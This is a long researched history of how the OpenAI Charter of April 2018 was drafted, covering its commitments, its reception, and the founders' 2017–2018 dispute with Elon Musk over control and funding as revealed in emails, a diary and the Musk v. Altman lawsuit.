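# Origins and Drafting of the OpenAI Charter of April 2018

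## What the Charter says and how it was announced

The OpenAI Charter is a one-page statement of principles that OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI research laboratory, published on 9 April 2018. It sets out the laboratory's mission and a handful of commitments under four headings. One unusual commitment is that if a suitable rival came close to building advanced AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter is not a legal charter, and it does not mention or amend OpenAI's separate certificate of incorporation.

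### OpenAI before the Charter

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, describing itself as a non-profit research company that would advance "digital intelligence" in whatever way was most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to earn a financial return (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. OpenAI's case for being a nonprofit was that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and that when it did, there should be a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

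Six people matter most to the Charter's history:

- Sam Altman, co-chair of OpenAI at its founding and president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, later became OpenAI's chief executive.
- Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, was the other co-chair and one of the donors.
- Greg Brockman came from the payments company Stripe to be chief technology officer.
- Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher, was research director.
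- Dario Amodei, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic, attended a dinner in mid-2015 at which, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*, Altman floated the idea of the laboratory.
- Shivon Zilis sat on the nonprofit's board by March 2019, without being an employee.

### The mission and the definition of AGI

The published Charter begins with OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is economic and doesn't require consciousness, and a system could meet it while remaining worse than people at many things nobody pays for. The 2015 announcement did not use the term AGI. It referred to human-level AI and to machines that might one day match people on virtually every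 intellectual task.

The Charter gives no test for whether a system meets its definition of AGI. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most tasks or most of the wages paid, and OpenAI did not specify which.

In the next sentence of the mission, OpenAI says it will try to build AGI itself, but will also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. This means OpenAI can succeed without building AGI first, and its promise to help a rival wouldn't make much sense otherwise.

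### Broadly distributed benefits

Under the first heading, OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It then states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in another party's interest, such as a trustee's duty to a beneficiary. The Charter does not give anyone in particular the power to enforce this duty.

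OpenAI also says it expects to need "substantial resources" and will minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could get in the way of broad benefit. OpenAI may have been preparing for investors, but the wording doesn't require that reading, because donors can have conflicts too. When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI (2018) cited a potential future conflict with Tesla's own work on AI.

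### Long-term safety and the merge-and-assist clause

The Charter's second section first commits OpenAI to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to promoting the adoption of that research across the field, then gives the clause that made the document famous.

OpenAI says it worries about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety ...". If two laboratories are both close to AGI, each has a reason to skimp on safety work, because the other might finish first in the meantime. If the laboratory that is behind stops competing and helps the leader, the leader can slow down without being overtaken by it.

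OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, another project if that project is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to building AGI before OpenAI is. The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", which presumably means that the other project has to want the help. It says a typical trigger "might be" that the other project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

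The clause requires two judgements, one about the rival's values and one about its chance of success, and the Charter doesn't specify who makes them. By default, OpenAI would, although it would have the most to lose if the answer to both were yes. It would also be poorly placed to estimate the rival's chances, since the best evidence would be in the rival's unpublished research. The wording leaves unclear whether OpenAI would have to give way if the two laboratories were nearly level, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be worst. Exact terms would have been difficult to write in 2018, though, because the rival project might not have existed yet.

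People usually call this the merge-and-assist clause, but the Charter does not use the word "merge". OpenAI introduced the word eleven months later, when it announced OpenAI LP, its new investor-funded company. OpenAI (2019) cited the Charter for its willingness to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if investors got reduced payouts or none. This goes further than the Charter, since one laboratory can assist another and remain separate. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, uses the more literal "stop-and-assist". In September 2026 it called on OpenAI to confirm that it still holds to the commitment and to describe any preparations for carrying it out.

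### Technical leadership and cooperation

OpenAI argues under the third heading that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also expects AI to affect society broadly before AGI arrives, and intends to lead in the areas that fit its mission and expertise.

This commitment is in tension with the clause about races, because a laboratory that fears a race is promising to stay near the front of one. OpenAI's answer, as far as the Charter contains one, is that a laboratory that has fallen behind no longer has influence it could use well. When the Charter was new, Packt Hub, a trade site for software developers, raised the related question of how easily an organisation could work at the technical frontier while also taking part in the conversation about safety and ethics.

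Under the last heading, cooperative orientation, OpenAI commits to working with other research and policy institutions and to providing public goods that help society on the way to AGI. It also says it expects safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in the future, which is the Charter's most visible break with OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement.

### Openness, and a missing word

In 2015 OpenAI had said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI similarly told the US tax authority in its application that it intended to make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis".

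The Charter is more guarded about publishing. OpenAI was still publishing most of its AI research, but it now expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would matter more. OpenAI's mission statement in its tax returns also lost a line about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities" in 2018, according to a year-by-year comparison in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026).

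This was only partly a reversal, because the Charter turned a reservation that OpenAI's leaders already held into a published expectation. Timelines Wiki summarises emails in which Altman proposed, before the launch, that the board should have to approve the release of any technology that could endanger humanity. In March 2016 Brockman got Musk's approval for a reply to *Wired* magazine saying that OpenAI was sharing all its research for now but might hold back dangerous technology in the long run. Even the founding announcement seems to have included a small qualification. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced it the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In that copy, AI was to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", whereas OpenAI's own page now has only "as possible".

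The Charter also doesn't mention OpenAI's nonprofit status, although that status hadn't changed by April 2018. The 2015 announcement had stated in its first sentence that OpenAI was a nonprofit and built its argument on that. Because of the omission, a company with investors could adopt the text unchanged, and OpenAI LP did take on the Charter's aims as its primary obligation. The published text doesn't show whether anyone left the status out to make that possible.

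### The announcement and its reception

OpenAI promised in its 20 February 2018 post about Musk's departure that in the coming months it would "articulate the principles" for its next phase, which would involve spending more on people and computing power. It published the Charter seven weeks later, in a blog post that Timelines Wiki dates to 9 April.

The day after the announcement, the technology news site The Next Web published *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), which focused on the definition of AGI and reduced the Charter to a wish to make machines smarter than people. It also referred to "sentient AI", which has no basis in the text. The article presented OpenAI's status as a nonprofit with no shareholders as reassuring. It mentioned the promise about rivals but misstated it, saying that OpenAI would abandon its research if another company seemed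 to be on the verge of AGI. It left out the conditions about the rival's values and safety, as well as OpenAI's commitment to assist the rival.

Programmers discussed the Charter on the forum Hacker News. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, gave it one sentence in its newsletter. The sentence mentioned OpenAI's expectation that it would publish less, its emphasis on long-term safety and its wish to avoid late-stage races, but not the definition that had drawn the press's attention.

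On 18 April, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, also took the Charter to Congress, testifying before a House subcommittee on information technology. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) mentioned the Charter twice. He said that it "governs" how OpenAI approaches its mission, and he gave it as an example of a norm he wanted to see spread, in which private organisations publicly commit themselves to standards. He had also urged developers to think carefully before releasing anything that others could easily use to cause harm, which gives some idea of the "security concerns" behind the Charter's sentence on publishing.

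Clark attached the Charter's full text to his testimony, which is useful because OpenAI's web pages change, as the 2015 announcement shows. The introduction above the Charter has also changed, and in an archived copy from January 2023 it still included the words "releasing a charter". But the mission and commitments in Clark's testimony match the current page apart from capitalization and layout, so today's commitments are the ones OpenAI published in April 2018.

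The Charter was still on OpenAI's site in June 2026. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's restructured company to publish it as the principles the company will use to carry out the mission. On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles*. He foresees periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" but does not promise to stop competing. By June, OpenAI (2026) was describing its work as guided by those five principles.

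### A document without a byline

The Charter is unsigned, whereas Brockman and Sutskever signed both the 2015 founding announcement and the 2019 OpenAI LP announcement. According to its introduction, it reflects a strategy refined over two years and feedback from "many people internal and external to OpenAI". Sutskever told The Next Web at the time that OpenAI's capabilities, safety and policy teams had each contributed, and that OpenAI had worked with other institutions to check that the principles "felt right" to people outside it. He did not name any of the people or institutions involved.

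Both statements come from OpenAI at the launch, and an organisation presenting its principles has good reason to describe them as widely shared. The statements may well be accurate, but they are compatible both with one person writing nearly all of the Charter and with a committee arguing over every line. The Charter states what OpenAI chose to promise, but the names of the drafters and their reasons have to come from private messages and later testimony.

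## Emails, texts and a diary from the fight over control, 2017 to early 2018

Most of OpenAI's private papers from this period are public because Musk sued. He first filed suit in a California state court on 29 February 2024, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding purpose for profit. Five days later OpenAI (2024) published a few of his old emails in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. Musk dropped that suit in June and filed a federal one, *Musk v. Altman*, in August. A much larger batch of emails and texts came out as court exhibits in November, and on 13 December OpenAI (2024) published its own selection in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

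Brockman's private diary came out last. Musk's lawyers got it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents, and quoted from it in a filing. OpenAI replied on 16 January 2026 with *The truth Elon left out*, which has longer extracts.

Both sides chose what to quote while trying to win a lawsuit, and parts of the documents are still redacted. The public copy of OpenAI's October 2025 motion has a blank space in place of the account of the 2017 talks (OpenAI, 2025).

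The copies also differ in places. On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever sent an email titled "Honest Thoughts", backing away from a deal with Musk. In the court exhibit, they say they had been considering a final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", which was a promise not to recruit colleagues after leaving. OpenAI's copy has "(even the non-solicit agreement)". The first wording could mean that the agreement made them hesitate, and the second that it was another concession they had been ready to make. The rest of the email makes the same argument in both versions.

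### The case for a for-profit

On 12 July 2017 Sutskever argued in an email to Musk and Brockman that hardware determines what AI researchers can discover. He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because people lose track of slower experiments and use a bigger model if an experiment runs faster. A laboratory with faster computers could therefore find things that others couldn't.

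He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train neural networks. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, although he thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

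The next day the three men discussed a merger with Cerebras, a chip start-up, and the conversation turned to OpenAI's structure. Brockman texted Zilis, then the go-between for Musk and OpenAI, about it. Musk had said that a nonprofit was definitely right early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed a sequence to Musk: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unspecified date. OpenAI blacked out what he wrote after that.

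On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI". Nobody in the released emails from that summer defends staying a nonprofit, though Altman was not included in the July exchanges.

### Musk's terms

The argument was about who would control the new company. At the end of August, Zilis sent Musk a summary of Brockman and Sutskever's concerns. As she understood it, their one non-negotiable was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. She thought they would accept near-full control by Musk for two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. They also wanted to raise far more than $100 million, since they expected the data centre alone to cost that much. Musk replied seven minutes later that she should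 encourage them to start a company, adding, "I've had enough."

In his 2026 testimony, Brockman described a meeting from about the same time. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Musk had just given each of his co-founders a Tesla, which Brockman took as an attempt to butter them up while Musk and Altman competed for their support. Sutskever had commissioned a painting of a Tesla for Musk in return. The others then refused Musk full control, and the friendly mood ended. The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk* reports Brockman's testimony that he was afraid Musk would hit him during a confrontation that year.

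The talks continued anyway. In a text exchange on 4 September, Zilis asked Brockman what power a given percentage of the shares would carry if the board decided everything. The reply included a message that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60". OpenAI attributes that message to Zilis, but Brockman almost certainly wrote it, because it comes in the middle of the answers to her questions.

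Musk set out his plan for the board on 13 September. Investors in the first round, in which he would hold a supermajority, would appoint four directors, though he didn't expect to fill those seats at once. Holders of common stock would elect three, in practice Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. With four votes of seven, Musk would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he said this would change quickly as investors and independent directors joined. He was aiming for a board of twelve or, more probably, sixteen. On a board of sixteen, his four seats would carry 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. Together with the other three founders' seats, they would make seven, short of a majority.

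The board was to grow from seven directors to sixteen, but under Musk's rules all but one of the existing directors had to agree before anyone could join or leave, so any two could block a newcomer. Since Musk would appoint four, his majority would end only if his own appointees let it. After that, nobody could remove his appointees without their consent. Musk apparently didn't see this as a trap. He wrote that boards of good, smart people almost never come down to one decisive vote, and that if everyone else they had invited was against them, "we should probably lose".

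Two days later Musk's wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In an account written during the lawsuit, OpenAI says Musk told them he needed majority equity to help accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he talked about his children controlling AGI when succession came up.

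### "Honest Thoughts"

Sutskever sent "Honest Thoughts" to Musk and Altman at 2:08 p.m., writing for himself and Brockman. They told Musk that, to work with him, they would give up equity and make themselves easy to fire. But they said his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they didn't trust his assurance that he wouldn't want it when the time came. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while telling them that he hated being one.

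They then appealed to Musk's own fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, "could create an AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared this fear, and that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

They also criticised Altman, although they credited him with standing his ground on control when they had not. They wrote that they didn't understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system is trained to minimise, by which they meant what he was really after. They couldn't see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals.

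They also criticized themselves, writing that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions and was why they hadn't pushed harder on control.

Less than seven months later, OpenAI promised in the Charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". The idea predated the 2017 dispute. When Musk and Altman were drafting the founding announcement in December 2015, Musk suggested saying that the power of digital intelligence should not be "overly concentrated". The people who ran OpenAI in April 2018 had just been through an argument about concentrated power. That argument probably made the principle more urgent, and it gave the founders a reason to apply it to their own laboratory as well as to Google. None of the released emails from 2017 mentions writing a statement of principles.

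Musk replied nine minutes after the email arrived, writing, "This is the final straw." He told them to either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. Within the hour he added that his earlier offer no longer stood. Altman wrote the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

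### Back to the nonprofit

On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would like to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't leave to do something else. Altman was happy with the nonprofit too, but he had lost a lot of trust in the other two and was taking ten days away to think about how much he wanted to work with them.

They disagreed about whether a nonprofit could pay for the research. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions.

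According to OpenAI, Zilis reported in early October that by commitment Musk meant two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some period, and a non-solicit agreement. They considered these terms but never accepted them. Zilis also told them that a for-profit with Musk might still be possible, though not for another six to nine months. A few weeks later Musk called the failure of the for-profit a happy accident because, he said, it could never have raised enough money, and he argued that OpenAI should merge into Tesla.

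### Brockman's diary

Brockman was blunter in his diary than in his emails. In September he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". Fortune (2026) called the diary the most damaging evidence Musk's side had and reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had quoted it in the January order that sent the case to trial. In "Honest Thoughts", the hope of a payoff had made Brockman and Sutskever too willing to accept Musk's terms, but the diary indicates that money was also a reason to refuse them.

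The entry that the lawyers fought over most is from 6 November 2017. In it Brockman ranked the options: first a "b-corp", by which he meant a public benefit corporation, with suitable control; then a nonprofit with lots of funding; then quitting to do their own thing. He preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. He went on:

- "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were running a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie".
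- "the true answer is that we want him out."
- Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".
- It would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and "pretty morally bankrupt".

Musk's lawyers presented these lines as a private confession that the founders were hiding their plans from a donor. OpenAI reads them as the writer working out why he could not honestly accept Musk's October terms, which he then did not accept.

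The surrounding text gives OpenAI's reading some support. Immediately after the line about not claiming to be committed, Brockman drafted what they would say to Musk instead, that they had concerns and wanted to see "the fundraising landscape". Later in the entry he recorded Musk's side of a conversation about raising money. Musk hadn't expected to supply 70% of the cash contributions, and thought donors would "run to the hills" when they heard the figure of $10 billion, but he was "super supportive" of their trying. Some of the context doesn't help OpenAI. Musk's filing ends the sentence about honesty at "still wanting to do the for profit", but Brockman's sentence continued with "just without him".

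Much depends on what the founders told Musk. Fortune reported that Brockman and Altman assured him at a meeting on 6 November that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. OpenAI says no one lied to him, and no one told him they had accepted his terms when they hadn't. The second denial is narrower than the accusation, since someone could promise to stay a nonprofit without conceding board seats or a non-solicit agreement. The Nightly reported that OpenAI's lawyer let Brockman explain his diary entries at the trial, a day after Musk's side had used them to portray him as a calculating opportunist. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever had decided that removing Musk felt wrong. That fits the diary, where he noted Sutskever's view that they "morally should not be kicking elon out".

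### The coin offering and Tesla

By January 2018 OpenAI was considering an initial coin offering (ICO), a way to raise money by selling a new digital token. OpenAI says the target was $10 billion and the plan involved a for-profit subsidiary. It also says that Musk agreed to the plan in mid-January and said OpenAI had solved its long-term funding problem.

On 21 January Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns about the ICO and possible unintended effects". He planned to consult the whole staff in confidence the next day because he thought their buy-in was important. Musk replied, "Absolutely", which shows only that he agreed to the consultation. The evidence that he had backed the ICO itself is OpenAI's later account. The exchange also shows that OpenAI's leaders were by then consulting staff on decisions of this size, a few months before they credited the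 Charter to feedback from many people inside and outside the organization.

Musk rejected the ICO on 31 January, saying it would cause "a massive loss of credibility". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, had just sent him a count of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, in which Google was far ahead with 83. "OpenAI is on a path of certain failure relative to Google," Musk wrote to the other founders. He said he would become much more involved if things improved, and would otherwise cut his involvement to near zero and publicly reduce his association with OpenAI.

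In the email, Musk named two possible paths, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and suggested that both might happen at once. Brockman replied that night in favour of expanding OpenAI. OpenAI summarises the email as Musk saying that OpenAI would certainly fail "unless we merged into Tesla", which goes further than what he wrote.

A few hours later, just before midnight, Karpathy wrote to Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach the scale to compete with Google. He added that it might even be making matters worse by publishing research that Google could copy. A for-profit would attract investors, he wrote, but building a product would take attention from research. He thought the most promising option was for OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would speed up Tesla's work on self-driving, and the extra car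 and truck sales would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman at 3:52 a.m. on 1 February. He wrote that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that Tesla was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", though its chances were small too.

### Musk's departure

Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff at a meeting on 20 February 2018. In a notice the same day, OpenAI referred to a "potential future conflict" with Tesla and said he would continue to donate and advise.

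By OpenAI's later account, Musk was leaving to build a competitor to Google's AGI work inside Tesla, so the notice somewhat understated the conflict by calling it "potential" and "future". The notice also did not mention that the founders had spent months fighting over control, that they had turned down a merger with Tesla, or that Musk, the departing co-chair, expected OpenAI to fail. Musk was a little more open a year later. Bloomberg News' *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX* (2019) reported that he mentioned disagreements about OpenAI's development as well as the engineering problems at his other companies.

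OpenAI's notice listed a new board of four without Musk, but on 25 March Zilis told him that he was "still technically on the board" and needed to send Altman a one-line email to resign. She suggested wording that made the resignation effective from 20 February. OpenAI's 2025 motion gives the effective date as 21 February and does not state when Musk sent the resignation. If he waited more than a week after her reminder, he was still formally a director when Altman emailed him the draft Charter on 2 April.

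### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders took his money for a charity and turned it into a business without his knowledge. He had given $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Donors usually can't sue over what a charity does with a gift, but Fortune explained that they can if they prove someone lied to them when they gave, which is why the diary mattered so much. Musk also had the September 2017 email in which Zilis told him that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit. The judge cited that email in sending the case to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

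OpenAI answered that Musk had wanted a for-profit all along, provided he ran it. His lawyers had quoted him as insisting on a 2017 call that OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI published the notes of that call, in which he asked how to "transition from non-profit" to something essentially philanthropic that was a "B-corp or C-corp or something" (a C-corp is an ordinary company), though he also said the nonprofit should still exist in some form.

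OpenAI is clearly right that Musk was not defending a purely nonprofit OpenAI in September, when he had a company registered to replace the nonprofit as the main organization. But this doesn't answer the complaint about November. He could have wanted a for-profit of his own and still have been misled about whether the others would build one without him.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, nine advisory jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide the merits of his claims. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that the judge accepted the finding. Musk could not sue over harm before the cut-off dates, which The American Bazaar gave as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021 for the three counts. OpenAI had argued in its motion that his claims expired long ago. Altman had sent Musk the draft announcement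 of OpenAI LP in March 2019, and Musk had asked him to say explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. They did not decide whether anyone had deceived Musk in 2017, whether his donations came with enforceable conditions, or which reading of the diary is correct. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested he would have a hard time, because when his time ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. The Ninth Circuit had apparently not ruled on the appeal by late October 2026.

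## Emails and a draft from the weeks before publication

On 31 January 2018, Brockman replied to Musk's warning that OpenAI was sure to fail against Google. He wanted OpenAI to expand, which he said would take custom AI hardware, a massive data centre, and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. He also wrote, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," and named four things OpenAI had to do to keep it. The Charter, published less than ten weeks later, overlaps with all four, though it leaves out the first thing he asked for.

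OpenAI published this email in December 2024. The draft Charter and Zilis's updates on fundraising became public as court exhibits. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects all of them. Its compiler checked every message against the originals.

### Brockman's "moral high ground"

Brockman's first point was that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", because AI would shake up society and "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". The Charter has "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." This is an odd use of a legal term, and two writers are unlikely to have come up with it independently within ten weeks. Whoever wrote the Charter's sentence had probably read Brockman's email or heard the phrase around the office. But Brockman could have picked it up from a colleague, so the match doesn't show that he wrote the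 sentence.

The Charter keeps his reason for staying a nonprofit but does not mention the nonprofit itself. It also adds the word "primary", which leaves room for lesser duties to others, such as investors.

Brockman may not have meant the nonprofit line as firmly as it sounds. In his diary the previous November, he had ranked a public benefit corporation above a nonprofit. In the January email, he told Musk that the people he and Sutskever had been talking to had an "appetite" for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing, and that Altman was working on a way to raise money without a public offering. "Try our best" also allows for failure. Still, he put the nonprofit line first on the list when writing to a donor who had just threatened to walk away.

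His second point was about safety. He wanted more work on controlling AI, not the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan for preferring life under communism to death in a nuclear war. That meant OpenAI would rather lose to Google than "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

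The Charter states the same fear more calmly, as a concern about a late-stage race without time for safety precautions. It goes much further than Brockman, who said what OpenAI would refuse to do. The merge-and-assist clause commits OpenAI to helping the rival and suggests odds and a time frame for when that should start. Nothing in his email resembles this clause, so the Charter's best-known promise must have come from somewhere else or from a later conversation.

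The other two points match more loosely. Brockman wanted OpenAI to give governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice", because he often heard that they mistrusted recommendations from companies. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to cooperate with "policy institutions" and share more policy research, but the text never mentions governments. Brockman also wanted people to see OpenAI as a provider of "public good to the research community" that kept other laboratories honest and open by example. In the Charter, OpenAI offers "public goods" to society in general, and warns in the next sentence that it will publish less.

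In the public parts of the email, Brockman did not mention a charter or any plan to publish principles, but OpenAI blacked out a passage just above the list. Brockman was also trying to win Musk over, and may have included some items because Musk would like them. The email is good evidence that these ideas were circulating among OpenAI's leaders by the end of January, but weaker evidence of how much any of them would have given up for those ideas.

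### Openness in January 2016

The Charter's sentence about publishing less has an older source. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk forwarded a complaint about his interviews praising open-source AI. The sender called the approach "actually very dangerous" and said that openness was no panacea for safety. The compiled emails redact the sender's name, but *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, a news list of the documents released during the 2026 trial, identifies him as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

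Sutskever replied within the hour. He took the worry to be about a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to very powerful AI. If that happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then a laboratory that had published everything would have made it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI. He accepted the argument and wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

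OpenAI quoted this exchange in March 2024 to show that Musk had never understood the mission as a promise to open-source AGI. The quotation ends with an ellipsis, which omits Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". In its April 2025 counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) quoted the same passage with a full stop in place of the ellipsis. Musk agreed to the whole email, so the missing words don't undo OpenAI's point about him, but they show that openness was partly a way to hire people, which OpenAI had less reason to advertise.

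Under the Charter, as in Sutskever's email, OpenAI would publish most of its research now and less later for safety reasons. The Charter leaves out recruitment and presents publishing as a public good. It is also vaguer about timing, with only "in the future" where Sutskever tied the change to getting close to AI. As a substitute for the reduced publishing, it adds a promise that sharing research on safety, policy and standards will matter more.

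The Charter also does not mention open source. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which the Charter left in force, commits it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit where applicable". By January 2018 OpenAI was less attached to publishing than its public image suggested. In the "moral high ground" email, Brockman explained to Musk why OpenAI did not stand out in a count of conference papers: "We don't encourage paper writing".

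So this part of the Charter had existed inside OpenAI for more than two years before it became public. The exchange doesn't show why the founders announced it in 2018. Karpathy had warned Musk in January 2018 that Google could copy whatever OpenAI published, which may also have been a reason to publish less. The only reason the Charter gives is "safety and security concerns".

### Raising money in the spring of 2018

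On 25 March, eight days before Altman sent Musk the draft Charter, Zilis told Musk that OpenAI's coin offering was off and that Altman was now considering an arrangement in which four or five large companies could invest. Their return would be limited to 50 times the investment if OpenAI ever reached what Zilis called "some semblance of money-making AGI". She wrote that the companies seemed willing "just for access reasons", presumably meaning early access to the technology.

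She wrote again on 23 April, two weeks after the Charter came out. Altman had confirmed that he would sell equity with a fixed maximum return, through "a rather unique subsidiary structure" that he wanted to explain to Musk himself. He hoped to move on a first round within four to six weeks. Most of the money would probably come from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and some perhaps from companies. According to OpenAI's counterclaims, the board considered a change in 2018 that would bring in $10 billion, the amount the founders estimated AGI would cost.

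These dates are relevant to the Charter sentence in which OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among "employees and stakeholders". The sentence can easily be read as a notice to future investors, because Altman was designing an investment and circulating the Charter in the same fortnight, and "stakeholders" can include shareholders. Companies that pay for access to AGI would also be a clear case of such a conflict, because they would want something that other people didn't get.

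But the founders had other reasons to write the sentence. They had admitted in "Honest Thoughts" that the hope of a payoff had distorted their judgement. In the same email they objected to buying the chip company Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns was "not aligned with OpenAI's mission". OpenAI had also just given a possible conflict with Tesla as its reason for Musk's departure. After such a year, even a nonprofit funded entirely by donations could have written the sentence. In their emails from these weeks, neither Zilis nor Altman connects the Charter to the fundraising.

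The investor reading is probably at least partly right. When Altman sent out the draft, he knew that the "substantial resources" might well come from people who wanted a return, and the text he sent was one they could accept. The emails don't show whether the person who first wrote the sentence had such people in mind.

According to the April update, OpenAI's Dota bots were improving so sharply that some people there worried AGI would come sooner than they had thought. That worry is relevant to the Charter's clause about races, but the Charter was already public by then, so the email can't show that the worry shaped it.

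### The 2 April draft

Altman emailed the Charter to Musk at 1:54 p.m. on 2 April 2018, copying Zilis. "We are planning to release this next week—any thoughts?" he wrote, and pasted in the text. Musk replied "Sounds fine" at 2:45 p.m.

Musk had worked much harder on OpenAI's first public statement. In December 2015 he told Altman it was "super important to get the opening summary section right" and wrote three paragraphs of it himself, which Altman revised and sent back about an hour later. In 2018 he suggested no changes, at least by email. He may still have been a director on paper, but Altman was consulting him as a former partner and donor, late in the process, when the text already had a release date. If Musk was one of the "many people internal and external" whose feedback OpenAI credits in the introduction, his only known contribution was two words of approval.

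The reply is more useful as evidence of what Musk knew. In the draft Altman sent him, OpenAI expected to publish less and did not promise to stay a nonprofit. Zilis had also told him the week before about investors with capped returns. He did not object to the draft. But a quick "Sounds fine" is poor evidence that he read it closely, and Altman did not point out the missing promise in his covering line.

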